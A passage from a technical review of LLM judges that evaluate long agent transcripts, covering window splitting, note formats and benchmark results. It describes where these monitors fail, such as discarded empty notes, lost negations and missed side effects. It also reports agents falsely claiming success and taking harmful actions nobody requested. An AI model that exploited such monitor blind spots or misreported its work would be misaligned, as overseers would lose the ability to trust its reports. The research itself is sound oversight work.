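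A planner can also write bad instructions. One of the printed examples is a four-choice question about what people plan to wear to a graduation. The planner wrote instructions for each worker to focus on one option and for the manager to give an overview of popular trends, but it included no instruction to choose among the four.

### Overlap and window size

Letting neighbouring windows share some text protects facts that lie across a cut. Xu and colleagues tried an overlap of 1,000 tokens with Llama 70B on four of the tasks. With windows of 16,000 tokens, the scores for retrieval and the masked character didn't change, and the score for summarising rose from 0.24 to 0.25. The score for open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, a larger loss than Llama's gain from splitting. With windows of 4,000 tokens, the largest change was a drop in the summarising score from 0.23 to 0.19. Overlap can't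 bring together facts tens of thousands of tokens apart, so it was unlikely to help with the masked character.

The best window size varied by model and task, from 2,000 tokens for Qwen on number finding to 64,000 for Llama 70B on the masked character. To avoid testing every size on all the data, Xu and colleagues tried each size on a few random documents and kept the one that scored best. They say three to five documents are enough to get close to the optimum, but five worked much better than three. Across three models and two tasks, using three documents achieved the best possible score in one of six cases, five documents in four, and ten documents in five. With three documents, the size selected for Llama on open questions was 2,000 tokens, which scored 0.55, slightly below the 0.56 it scored when reading the whole. A judge that looks for rare violations would probably need more examples,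 since a handful of transcripts may not contain any violations.

### How well 2026 models read in one pass

The case for splitting is weaker if newer models lose less accuracy on long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tests this for judges, using long-context pairs from a benchmark that *LongRM* (2025) built from existing datasets of questions with known answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 216 of these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 are Anthropic models.

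| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Number of pairs | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 without reasoning shows no steady decline. Sampling error alone could move most of these scores by 10 to 15 points, and the nine pairs at 64,000 tokens are too few to show much. But none of the four judges' log-losses doubled between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, an eightfold increase in input, so loss did not grow faster than length over this range.

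That doesn't rule out a collapse on longer inputs. GPT-4o's accuracy at number finding was also nearly the same at 32,000 tokens (63%) as at 1,000 (67%), but had fallen by almost half at 128,000.

The order of the two responses may also have affected the results, because GPT-5.6 and Opus saw each pair in only one order. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that on one dataset of long outputs, GPT-5.2 picked the response in the same position after the order was reversed for 55.6% of pairs. On the shorter pairs of another benchmark, reversing the order changed only 9.7% of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning and 1.4% with it.

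Choosing between two answers is also quite different from finding a fault in an agent's run. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests models on labelling every step of a run as correct or not. On the longest quarter of the runs in each dataset, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, and accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Gemini with reasoning lost comparatively little accuracy, while the version without it lost a lot. These drops don't show that splitting the run into windows would help, since recognising the first error may require information from much earlier in the run.

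Judges can miss things for reasons other than length. *To Jev or Not to Jev* also had models judge 292 runs of web agents, after cutting the agent's reasoning to 400 characters and the final page to 12,000. The general-purpose models were good at detecting needless repetition, with F1 scores of 84–90%, but scored only 27–34% on unintended side effects.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge in a commercial system that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed, and the more a problem depended on several turns, the less often the judge caught it. Food orders rarely take a very long conversation, so length probably isn't the main explanation. The judge's rubric may be partly responsible, since it covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Evidently, a judge can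 have difficulty with facts spread over a conversation even when the conversation is short.

### The length at which splitting pays

Xu and colleagues report scores for splitting only at 128,000 tokens, so their results don't show the length at which it starts to help. On retrieval, Llama 70B made no errors when reading whole inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, so splitting could improve its score only on longer ones. GPT-4o made no errors on whole inputs even at 128,000 tokens, so splitting could not improve its score there.

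More recent comparisons, all on question answering, mostly favour reading the whole when it fits. *ChunkRank* (2026) compared a single call with a simple split system in which code takes the first non-empty answer from any window. The two were within 2 points of each other on two sets of questions (36% against 35%, and 59% against 57%, with splitting slightly ahead). On questions that require combining several facts, the single call got 55.1% and the split system 34.6%. The gap is partly due to the test's design, which cut documents averaging only 1,300 tokens into pieces of 256. The split system also had no final model to combine the answers, so the result gives little evidence of how well one would have done.

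*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested splitting documents into windows and having a model combine the notes from each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 817 questions about documents of 100 pages or more, which it read as page images. It scored 0.193 with splitting and 0.204 with a single request, even though the API shrinks and joins pages when a request contains too many. Splitting avoided that problem but didn't improve the score. The paper's explanation is that windows lose context from the rest of the document, and the final step can't recover evidence missing from the notes. Both scores are far below the 0.444 that the model reached on shorter documents.

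These results give little reason to expect better answers from splitting an input that fits in the context window of a strong 2026 model. At least for question answering, the length at which splitting helps seems to have risen from tens of thousands of tokens towards the limit of the window. For smaller models, splitting probably still helps at shorter lengths, since Haiku's score was already lower at 32,000 tokens. These results don't establish the length at which splitting helps when judging agent runs.

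Speed or cost can still be a reason to split. Xu and colleagues point out that the workers can run at the same time, so the wait is roughly the time for one window plus the manager's call. The total amount of text to read stays about the same, plus the notes, so splitting saves money only if the workers are cheaper models. They derive this from formulas and did not measure it.

### Transcripts that no model can read whole

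If a transcript is longer than any available context window, no model can read it whole. The alternatives to splitting it are to drop part of it or to choose which parts to read.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service runs that sees only the beginning and end of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters. It never sees more than the first 600 characters of any tool result. Models can read far more than 12,000 characters, which is only about 3,000 tokens, so the limit was a design choice. In the refund example, such a cut could remove windows 2 and 3, along with the check and two of the three refunds. The study's main finding is that judges pass too many failed runs. Missing text could contribute to this, because a judge can't fail a run for a step it doesn't see.

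Choosing passages can work better than dropping the middle of a text that is too long for the model's window. In *Periscope* (2026), a small model ranks the pieces of a long text and answers a question from the best ones, about 9,000 tokens in all. Reading the whole text was 3.9 points more accurate when the texts fit into a window of 131,000 tokens. Reading the selected pieces was 3.3 points more accurate when 44% of the texts were too long for the window, and the two methods tied when all of them were.

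The result depends heavily on how the program selects passages. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 70B answer open questions from passages found by keyword search, its score fell from 0.56 to 0.14. With a search based on similarity of meaning, it was 0.38. Searching is harder for a judge, because the kind of violation to search for is often unknown in advance.

Better readers still help when a transcript must be split, because they allow larger windows. A 512,000-token transcript makes 32 windows of 16,000 tokens or 8 windows of 64,000. If two related details lie at random positions, the chance that both are in the same window is about 3% with 32 windows and 12.5% with 8. Related details in real transcripts are often closer together than random placement would put them, but many facts would still depend on details in different windows.

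A model can also read the windows in order and keep updating a single summary. The classic comparison of this method with merging separate summaries is *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), from when GPT-4 could take only 8,000 tokens. GPT-4 summarised 100 recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens, with both methods. Four annotators marked every passage that confused them, and found 840 coherence errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The merged summaries had lower rates of every type of error except inconsistency, where the rates were almost equal.

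Small windows seem to have caused much of the trouble with updating. When Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, updated its summary after every 2,048 tokens, 78.6% of sentences were free of coherence errors, compared with 91.1% when it merged. With windows of 88,000 tokens, which need far fewer updates, updating scored 90.9% and merging 90.3%. But the large windows also led to omissions, which these scores don't measure. The summary of one family saga left out the entire story of the first generation.

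Annotators preferred the updated summaries for level of detail in 83% of comparisons and the merged ones in 11%, although they slightly favoured the merged ones overall (54% to 44%). A final judge may need detail more than coherence, since one omitted refund can change the verdict. But the annotators worked without the books, so they couldn't check whether the extra details were correct.

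## Experiments that vary what the notes contain

After choosing the windows, a designer must decide what each note should contain. Several experiments change the notes while keeping most of the rest of the system fixed. All of them study question answering or summarising, so their results apply only indirectly to judging.

LLM×MapReduce has the best-known note format. For each window, the model fills in four fields:

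- **Extracted information:** facts in the window that bear on the question
- **Rationale:** the reasoning from those facts to an answer
- **Answer:** what the window suggests the answer is
- **Confidence:** a score out of 5

Zhou and colleagues wanted notes that were longer than a bare answer but not very long. A bare answer gives the final call nothing to combine with other windows, while a very long note slows the system down and may distract the final call with irrelevant material.

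If the model finds nothing relevant in a window, it replies "NO INFORMATION" and the program discards the note. For very long inputs, the compression step can also return "NO INFORMATION" for a group of notes, which removes the whole group.

Separate calls may use the confidence scale differently, so Zhou and colleagues include a scored example in the prompt. Its short text describes Jerry, an 18-year-old who can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that he can swim gets 5 points because the text states it. The claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0. By this standard, the window 3 judge in the refund example should not have given 5 points to "Refunded without checking the order".

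Zhou and colleagues call this "in-context confidence calibration", although it only gives the calls a common scale and doesn't measure how well calibrated the scores are.

Qwen2-72B averaged 54.7 on InfiniteBench, a set of long-text tasks, when it read the inputs whole, and 66.0 with the full LLM×MapReduce system. About two thirds of that gain comes from one task, key-value retrieval, where its score rose from 29.0 to 98.8. Its score on open questions rose by only about one point, and its score on number finding fell from 59.7 to 54.3.

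### Facts matter more than confidence scores

Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of the design and tested Llama3-70B again. The English average covers summarising, answering open and four-choice questions, and naming a masked character.

| Version | Retrieval | English understanding | Code debugging | Number finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.56 | 41.23 | 62.94 | 91.43 |
| Without confidence anchoring | 96.00 | 39.18 | 58.12 | 90.00 |
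| Without anchoring or the note format | 97.14 | 25.93 | 46.45 | 56.00 |

The numbers are the same in the 2024 preprint and in the version Zhou and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2025.

Removing the anchoring lowered the English average by about 2 points, and removing the note format as well lowered it by another 13. For number finding, the two drops were 1.4 and 34 points. A window's own answer is often useless for that task, as the example of the second smallest number showed, so the final call needs the numbers themselves.

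This suggests that a designer should get the right facts into the notes before refining the confidence scores. But no row of the ablation removes the facts alone. The last row removes the whole format, including the rationale. The middle row removes the anchoring but apparently not the confidence field, so it doesn't show what happens without any score. The models' output also varied somewhat at random, and the table has no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

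*ToM*, a later system by Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), keeps the same four fields but gives more weight to confidence and combines the notes differently. LLM×MapReduce combines notes in document order. In ToM, a small model first divides each window into sections with headings and subheadings. A program then clusters these sections by meaning, a larger model summarises each cluster, and the process repeats until the sections form a tree. The larger model writes notes at the bottom of the tree and merges them on the way up, so it can merge notes on the same topic early even if their windows are far apart.

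When Guo and colleagues removed the confidence scores, accuracy on four-choice questions about very long texts fell from 85% to 78%. Scores on four sets of open questions fell by 4.6 to 8.0 points. ToM merges notes at every level of the tree, so it may have to resolve more conflicts between them than LLM×MapReduce. However, the four-choice result comes from only 100 questions. According to the caption, the ablation used DeepSeek-V3, but most of the full-system scores match those of GPT-4o in the main results.

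Removing the upper levels of the tree lowered scores by 2.0 to 6.3 points. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 85% on the four-choice questions, compared with 72% for LongAgent, an earlier system in which a leader model exchanges messages about the windows with a separate model for each one. On open questions about very long texts, the full system had an F1 score of 41.2, compared with 38.0 for LongAgent. The paper's text gives this gain as almost 12 points, but its results table shows about 3. The main comparison doesn't include LLM×MapReduce, so it can't show how much the tree adds to the four-field format.

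Grouping by topic might help a judge too. Notes on the three refunds would probably be in the same group, where a model could add the amounts before compressing anything. But it couldn't add amounts the notes left out. ToM also starts by searching for the windows most relevant to the question, which a judge can't easily do for an unexpected violation.

### The risk of discarding empty notes

Dropping the "NO INFORMATION" notes makes sense for retrieval tasks such as finding the value for one key, because a window without that key adds nothing. It is riskier in judging, because a detail that looks harmless in one window may matter in light of other windows, which that window's judge does not see.

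Suppose each window judge in the refund example has to report evidence that the agent broke a rule. The judge of window 4 sees one refund of $150, well within the $500 limit, and replies "NO INFORMATION". That is a reasonable answer for window 4 alone. But the program discards this reply, so the final judge can count at most $380 in refunds and will miss the violation.

Window 2 could disappear from the notes for the same reason. The agent checked the order and paid an acceptable refund, so there is nothing to report. The final judge would then read note 3's mistaken claim that the agent never checked the order, with no other note to contradict it.

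Discarding empty notes also removes reports the final judge needs to establish that no manager approved the refunds. The problem is worse if the program doesn't record which notes it removed.

A simple alternative is to keep one line for every window, with required entries such as "refunds: none; approval: none". At 30 tokens each, 100 such lines would add only 3,000 tokens to the final judge's input. None of these experiments tests this change, and the window judge would still have to decide which other details to mention.

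### What extraction loses

A model that extracts facts must select what to keep. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) measured the loss from this selection by comparing extracted facts with verbatim passages in a system that answers questions about long conversations.

The system stores each conversation as small items. When a question arrives, it searches for relevant items, reranks them and gives the top 15 to GPT-4o to answer from. In one version, the items are passages of about 512 characters copied from the conversation. In the other, GPT-4o mini reads 40 turns at a time and writes down facts, decisions, events and similar details, each with a supporting quotation and a turn number. Both versions use the same search, ranking and answering model.

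The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks. LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 300 turns, and LongMemEval-S has a history of about 115,000 tokens for each question.

| Stored items | LoCoMo (699 questions) | LongMemEval-S (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim passages | 43.9 | 67.4 |
| Extracted facts | 28.0 | 45.4 |
| Both | 42.5 | 64.6 |

Passages beat extracted facts by 15.9 points on the first benchmark and 22.0 on the second. Storing both was slightly worse than storing passages alone, but the differences were not statistically significant.

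The gap between passages and extracted facts on LoCoMo persisted in several checks. Facts are shorter than passages, but supplying up to 60 of them instead of 15 raised accuracy only from 28.0% to 29.2%. Extracting with the stronger GPT-4o made almost no difference on a subset of the conversations. When Claude models both extracted the facts and answered the questions, passages led by 20.7 points. The official version of Mem0, a memory product that extracts facts, scored 54.7% on a wider set of questions, compared with 69.9% for passages.

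Some of the difference comes from the size of the items, because a longer passage keeps neighbouring sentences together. To separate this effect from that of lost content, An cut the verbatim text into sentence-sized items and gave the answering model about as much text as it got with passages. These items scored 6.6 points below the longer passages, and extracted facts scored 16.3 points below them in the same comparison. Most of the remaining 9.7 points probably come from lost content.

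Paraphrasing can change a sentence's meaning even when the model picks the right sentence to summarize. One test conversation contained the programming instruction "Please use type hints everywhere". A summary kept the preference for type hints but dropped "everywhere". A similar change in a judge's notes could decide the verdict. If a customer writes "never contact my employer" and the note records this as "prefers contact by email", a later email to the employer no longer looks like a clear breach.

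More often, the model didn't extract the fact at all. An examined 58 questions that the system answered correctly from passages but not from extracted facts, and for which the answer appeared in a single turn:

- For 17, the answer was in none of the stored items.
- For 23, it survived only in a field of surrounding text that the program had copied, and the model had never extracted it as a fact.
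- For 18, the model had extracted it, but the system still failed to answer from it.

The missed facts included implied personal details, feelings, casual references to dates, and negative statements, such as what someone did not want. Missing negative statements is especially worrying for a judge, since many rules and instructions prohibit an agent from doing something.

Extraction still performed worse, even though every extracted fact had its own quotation. A quotation field only preserves the wording of facts the model noticed, so the notes still lack any facts it missed.

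Extraction did win one test, in which An planted facts in artificial conversations and asked questions that combined several of them. Each fact was a clean statement that matched one of the extractor's categories. The system passed 81.0% of the questions with extracted facts, compared with 55.5% for the best system using passages. So extraction can work very well if the designer knows beforehand what kinds of facts will matter. The required fields in a judge's note format depend on the same foresight.

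### Would the gap be the same for a judge?

An's extractor works before anyone has asked a question, whereas a window judge already has the rules, so it should lose less of anything they mention. A rule that limits refunds, for example, should make the judge more likely to record refunds. This advantage is much smaller for violations that no rule or instruction anticipates.

The verbatim system's main advantage, however, is that it can search the original text once the question is known, and the final judge can't. The window judges have to choose their quotations before anyone has compared the windows, and quoting everything would reproduce the transcript. So the experiment shows the risk of rewriting evidence, but not that notes made only of quotations would work.

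Another experiment gives some idea of how much text a system can remove. An used a compression tool that deletes words from passages and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy on LoCoMo was 47.4% with the full text, 46.9% when the tool was set to keep three quarters, and 36.9% when it was set to keep half. A useful note on a long window would normally be far shorter than half the window, so the window judge needs to choose its quotations carefully.

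Quotations may also increase false alarms. LoCoMo includes 446 trick questions that the system should refuse to answer. The system refused 15.0% of them when given extracted facts and 6.5% when given passages. According to An, the passages often contain a tempting detail, which the answering model gives as its answer. A final judge might similarly treat a suspicious quotation as proof of a violation, although nobody has tested this in transcript judging.

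### Quotations beside summaries or instead of them

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested source passages in a design closer to two-stage judging. Llama models summarised windows of 8,000 tokens and then merged the summaries step by step. The inputs were 151 sets of US court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, and 194 recent books, averaging about 133,000 tokens.

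The merging model read summaries alone, summaries with source sentences, or source sentences alone. A separate model, trained to identify important sentences, chose the source sentences from each window. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter model and measure, from 0 to 100, how well the facts in the final summary match those in an expert's summary.

| What the merging model reads | Court cases | Books |
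|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and source sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Source sentences | 42.7 | 23.5 |

Adding source sentences to the summaries helped a little, but replacing the summaries with them gave much worse results, especially on books. Ou and Lapata found that summaries made from source passages alone often dwelt on casual dialogue or scene descriptions. A passage may take a hundred words to describe an event that a summary covers in one sentence, which leaves less room for other events.

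Raising the token limit for merging improved the score but did not solve the problem. In a version that selected passages by keyword search, the smaller Llama model scored 23.3 on books when merging up to 8,000 tokens at a time and 27.9 when merging up to 32,000. It scored 37.8 with summaries alone and the original limit.

Source passages alone scored best on other automatic measures, but those measures reward agreement with the source, which favors summaries built from copied text. Ou and Lapata also checked the claims about one book by hand. With summaries and source sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for summaries alone and 48.8% for source sentences alone. One book is too small a sample to establish the size of the effect, but the ranking matches the table.

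Differences between the tasks explain much of why this result differs from An's, in which verbatim passages beat extracted facts. An's system had to find details that answered a known question, while Ou and Lapata's had to cover the important events in a whole document. A judge of long transcripts has to understand the course of the run and also check particular details. In both experiments, a mixture of rewritten and original text did about as well as the best alternative, or better.

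The method of choosing quotations also matters. Ou and Lapata had the model cite numbered passages in its summaries, then kept the passages it cited most often. With the 70-billion-parameter model, summaries plus these passages scored 46.8 on court cases and 40.8 on books, slightly worse than summaries alone. They found that models had trouble producing accurate citations, even with explicit instructions.

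Locations can still be useful in a judge's notes, because a message number lets a program fetch the cited message and check that the quotation appears there word for word. If it doesn't, the program can send the note back to the window judge for correction before the final judge reads it. This check would catch invented quotations, but a real quotation can still mislead without its context.

### A note format for a judge

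These experiments support some parts of a note format better than others. In the table, "tested" means the item was tested on question answering or summarising, and "inferred" means it follows from how two-stage judging works.

| What the note should contain | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and reasoning as well as a conclusion | Tested together | Scores fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues removed the whole format |
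| Short quotations beside the findings | Tested | Source sentences improved merged summaries for Ou and Lapata |
| The message number of each quotation | Inferred | A program can check the wording, and the final judge can put events in order |
| Amounts and identifiers | Mostly inferred | The final judge needs them to add totals and match mentions of the same object |
| Open commitments | Inferred | A later window may contain the breach |
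| What the window could not settle | Inferred | It separates "not in this window" from "never happened" |
| An entry for every window, even an empty one | Inferred | The final judge can see that a window judge looked |

A little more evidence supports including amounts and identifiers. *Cognitive Scaffold* (2026) describes a memory system for research agents in which the compression step must preserve numbers and named entities. The system beat its baselines on three research benchmarks and reduced invented content in the compressed text to 5.3%. Those results are for the whole system, which can also retrieve precise evidence later, so they don't show how much the rule about numbers contributes.

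For the refund example, a note on window 3 could look like this:

| Field | Note on window 3 |
|---|---|
| Refunds | $180 for order 4471, message 62: "I've refunded $180 to your card." |
| Order checks | None in this window |
| Manager's approval | None in this window |
| Open commitments | None |
| Not settled here | Whether the agent checked order 4471 earlier, and how much it has refunded this customer in total |

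With four notes like this, the final judge can add up the refunds and match order 4471 with the check in window 2. If window judges also give confidence scores, the score for "none in this window" should cover only that statement, not the stronger claim that the agent never checked.

The format works well here because the designer knew both rules and chose fields to match them. To catch the email that breaks the earlier promise not to contact a customer's employer, the designer would have to add a field listing everyone the agent contacted, and that list could be long in a run with hundreds of messages.

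## Experiments on judges that read notes in place of the transcript

A few studies go beyond question answering and summarising to test judges that assess agent runs from model-written descriptions instead of the runs themselves. Each description usually covers a single action, whereas a window judge's note may have to cover dozens.

### Choosing between runs from written accounts

The most thoroughly tested example is Behavior Judge, the system in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that picks the best of several attempts at a desktop task.

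For every action, a vision model receives the action and two screenshots, one taken before it and one taken three seconds after. If the action used the mouse, the program marks the pointer's position and adds an enlarged view of the area around it. The model then lists what changed. Its instructions are never to assume that an action worked without clear evidence on the screen.

A second model receives the user's request and, for each attempt, the list of changes plus the first and last screenshots. It compares all the attempts in one call and names the best. It therefore has slightly more to go on than a final judge, because it can look at the end state itself. (The judge prompt in the paper's appendix promises the model every screenshot in order. This conflicts with the description of the method, and the prompt may come from an earlier version or a baseline.)

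The main tests used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a Linux desktop. With one attempt per task, an agent running on GPT-5 Mini completed 49.8% of them. With ten attempts, the success rate depended on what the second model read:

| What the second model read about each attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A summary of the whole attempt in 3 to 6 sentences | 55.0% |
| Five screenshots at even intervals | 56.0% |
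| A separate caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| The changes caused by each action | 60.2% |

The lists of changes beat the captions by 3.4 points, or about 12 tasks. The paper gives no error bars, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. It compares choosing among all the attempts at once with a series of pairwise contests. With only two attempts, both methods make a single comparison of the same kind, yet their success rates were 64.7% and 62.8%, a difference of 1.9 points. The 3.4-point lead is larger than that, but not by much.

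None of the alternatives in the table gave the second model a whole attempt. Attempts could last up to 100 steps, so five screenshots leave out most of a long one. The experiment only compares ways of shortening an attempt, so it can't show whether notes work better than the full attempt.

Seeing several attempts side by side may also have helped the judge a good deal. The researchers adapted an existing judge, WebJudge, to score each attempt separately from 1 to 5, and kept the attempt with the highest score. This gave a success rate of 50.4%, barely above that of a single attempt. WebJudge is a different system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring attempts separately. A final judge usually has only one transcript, so it can't benefit from comparing attempts.

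The choice of attempt matters only when some attempts succeed and others fail. When GPT-5 made the ten attempts, this was true of 159 tasks. Behavior Judge chose an attempt that passed the benchmark's automatic checks for 78.4% of these tasks. Based on the paper's other figures, a random choice would have passed about 62% of the time.

People then inspected the 35 tasks where the checks had marked the choice as wrong. They accepted most of these choices, since the checks allow only one predefined solution, and this raised the accuracy to 92.8%. But the paper describes no similar inspection of the choices that the checks had accepted, and reviewing only the rejected choices can raise the score but not lower it.

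### Errors in the notes and errors in the verdict

Twelve failures remained after the inspection, and the researchers blame eight on wrong or missing facts in the notes. In one case, the user wanted more vibrant colours in a photo and the agent set the vibrancy to −17. The model that wrote the notes missed the minus sign and recorded 17, which made the agent's mistake look like a success. The enlarged views did little to prevent such errors.

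The other four failures involved attempts where the agent handed work to a separate coding agent. The coding agent could finish a task in one step, which made for a very short account. In some attempts, the main agent didn't notice that the code had worked, redid the task by hand and overwrote the correct result. The accounts of those attempts were long and full of plausible actions, and the judge preferred them. One of the tasks was to hide the spreadsheet rows containing "N/A".

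A final judge could make the same mistake if the notes give one line to a decisive window and a page to each of several routine windows. Requiring the same fields for every window might reduce this risk, though Behavior Judge didn't test it.

The researchers also tried different models in the two roles. The judged attempts, ten per task, came from Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model whose average success rate without selection was 33.3%.

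| Model that wrote the notes | Model that chose | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 44.7% |
| Qwen | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

Using GPT-5 to choose among attempts added 7 to 9 points, while using it to write the notes added only 2 to 4. But in question answering, He and colleagues found that a better summariser helped more than a better reader. The results may differ because describing one change on a screen is fairly easy, while comparing ten attempts is hard. A window judge has to decide what matters in a long stretch of text, so its work is probably closer to that of the summarisers in question answering.

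This is compatible with the eight failures caused by notes. GPT-5 filled both roles in that experiment, and when the judge is strong, a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to come from the notes.

Requiring the judge to cite facts from the notes raised the success rate by only about one point in each of two tests, which is three or four tasks.

### Judging one run from descriptions of its pages

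In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges that, unlike Behavior Judge, give a verdict on a single run. They collected 1,302 runs by web agents, and experts labelled each as a success or a failure.

One of the judges, taken from an earlier system called NNetNav, works from notes. A model compares a text outline of each page with that of the next and describes what changed. Llama 3.3 reads these descriptions and rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

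Lù and colleagues also built a simpler judge that uses no notes and reads the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the final page. The results below are for the version that used Llama 3.3 and a text outline of that page. Precision is the share of runs the judge passed that had really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passed.

| Judge, both using Llama 3.3 | Precision | Recall |
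|---|---|---|
| NNetNav: descriptions of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Simple judge: actions, reasoning and final page | 67.7% | 79.0% |

For every 100 runs that had succeeded, the judge with notes wrongly passed about 75 failed runs and the simple judge about 38. The judges also differ in their prompts, scoring and access to the final page, so the notes may not cause the whole gap. But the result shows that describing every page change doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

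Another comparison in the same study changes fewer things at once. Two versions of a judge called AER use GPT-4o and read the agent's thoughts and actions. One also sees the final screenshot, while the other reads a model-written caption of it. Precision was 67.6% with the screenshot and 67.7% with the caption, so using the caption did not lower overall precision.

The screenshot did better on tasks that depend on images (61.2% against 56.0%), while the caption did better on complex office tasks (66.7% against 59.3%). The paper gives no error bars for these differences. Captioning one page is also much easier than writing a note on a long window.

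Lù and colleagues describe a run in which the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim as fact and passed the run. If a window judge copied such a claim into its note, the final judge would have no page or tool result to check it against.

A note should therefore separate what the agent said it did from what the page or tool result shows. Behavior Judge does something similar by giving its note-writing model the action and the screenshots, but not the agent's own account.

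### Finding evidence and drawing the right conclusion

In a two-stage judge, the window judge selects evidence and the final judge draws conclusions from it. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about both steps, although none of its judges reads notes.

The experiments used recordings of people working on computers, with a median of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded a run for each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced coherent runs that didn't do what the user had asked. In one 115-step example, the instruction is to draw a triangle in a logo, but the person draws a pentagon. The later recolouring and export go as requested, so the run looks successful unless the judge checks the shape.

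A direct judge received the whole run in one call, with a reduced screenshot and an action for each step. A judge with tools could search the record and open any screenshot. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successful runs and the accuracy on failed runs) for four of the models on 528 difficult runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Whole run in one call | With tools |
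|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Of the eight models tested with and without tools, four did better with tools and four did worse. Gemma opened about one screenshot per run on average and GPT-5.5 opened about 12, so a strong model can reach better verdicts while looking at a small part of the visual record.

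The way Lù and colleagues selected the difficult runs may have put tools at a disadvantage. They chose runs that three open models had often misjudged when using tools, and similar models may find the same runs hard. On the 683 easier runs, tools lowered Qwen's score by only 2.4 points and raised Gemma's by 0.9. GPT-5.5 still gained 8.2 points with tools.

The software around each model also differed between the two conditions, so the gains and losses don't measure the effect of evidence selection alone. A judge with tools can go back for another screenshot, so GPT-5.5's gain doesn't carry over to a design with only one round of notes.

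Judges also misinterpreted the evidence. In one run, a project update went to a company-wide channel against the user's instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Judges had trouble with runs that achieved the main goal but included a harmful action nobody had requested. GPT-5.5 both rejected the run and named the right type of failure in only 24% of these cases, compared with 78% for runs that missed the main goal. This measure counts a rejection for the wrong reason as a miss, so GPT-5.5 may have rejected more than 24% of the harmful runs.

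Two further tests show how much a judge needs the instruction and the middle of the run. Without the user's instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B passed all 273 mismatched runs and 246 of 251 matched ones. A window judge that doesn't know the full request might likewise write reassuring notes for both kinds of run. With the instruction but only the last screenshot, balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing.

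### Shortening a run without rewriting it

LiteTrajEval's single judge reads a trimmed run instead of notes. Fixed rules mark each step's output as normal, a warning or an error. If the run exceeds 50,000 characters, the program shortens the longest normal outputs first and errors last. In the refund example, it would probably keep the order check and the three refunds word for word, because their outputs are short.

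*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* compares this method with AgentRx, which makes many model calls and assesses individual steps before diagnosing the run. Both systems used GPT-5-mini to locate the failures in 73 failed runs. The table shows how many of the failures marked by people each system located to within three steps. It leaves out the few runs where the system found nothing wrong.

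| Type of run | LiteTrajEval | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant tasks | 83.1% | 45.4% |
| Retail customer service | 82.1% | 59.2% |

LiteTrajEval also cost about a sixth as much. However, the scoring doesn't penalize naming extra steps, and LiteTrajEval can list several candidates. In the paper's worked example, it lists three steps, while AgentRx lists one. All 73 runs had failed, so the test also can't measure false alarms, and a judge that found fault with every run would have had a perfect detection rate.

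The researchers didn't give the same judge the untrimmed runs, so the effect of trimming is unknown. The retail runs averaged about 36,000 characters, well below the limit, and many probably needed no trimming. The retail result is therefore better evidence about using one call or many than about trimming. It suggests that assessing steps separately can do worse than a single reading when the run fits within the limit.

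The trimming rules, applied without any model, found a suspicious output in only 31% of the failed retail runs. They flagged nothing in the rest, so the program may cut a long output there even if it contains the decisive detail.

### When recall is not detection

None of these studies uses the same long transcripts to compare a single-pass judge with a final judge that reads only notes on windows of each transcript. A fair comparison would need transcripts with known faults and a measure that doesn't reward a judge for flagging everything.

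Recall alone is not enough, as Mohammadi shows with the simulated support desk. Every faulty run there has a clean original, so he can compare how often a judge flags each. He calls the difference paired discrimination:

```
paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from
```

The value is 1 if the judge flags every faulty run and none of the clean originals, and 0 if it flags both equally often.

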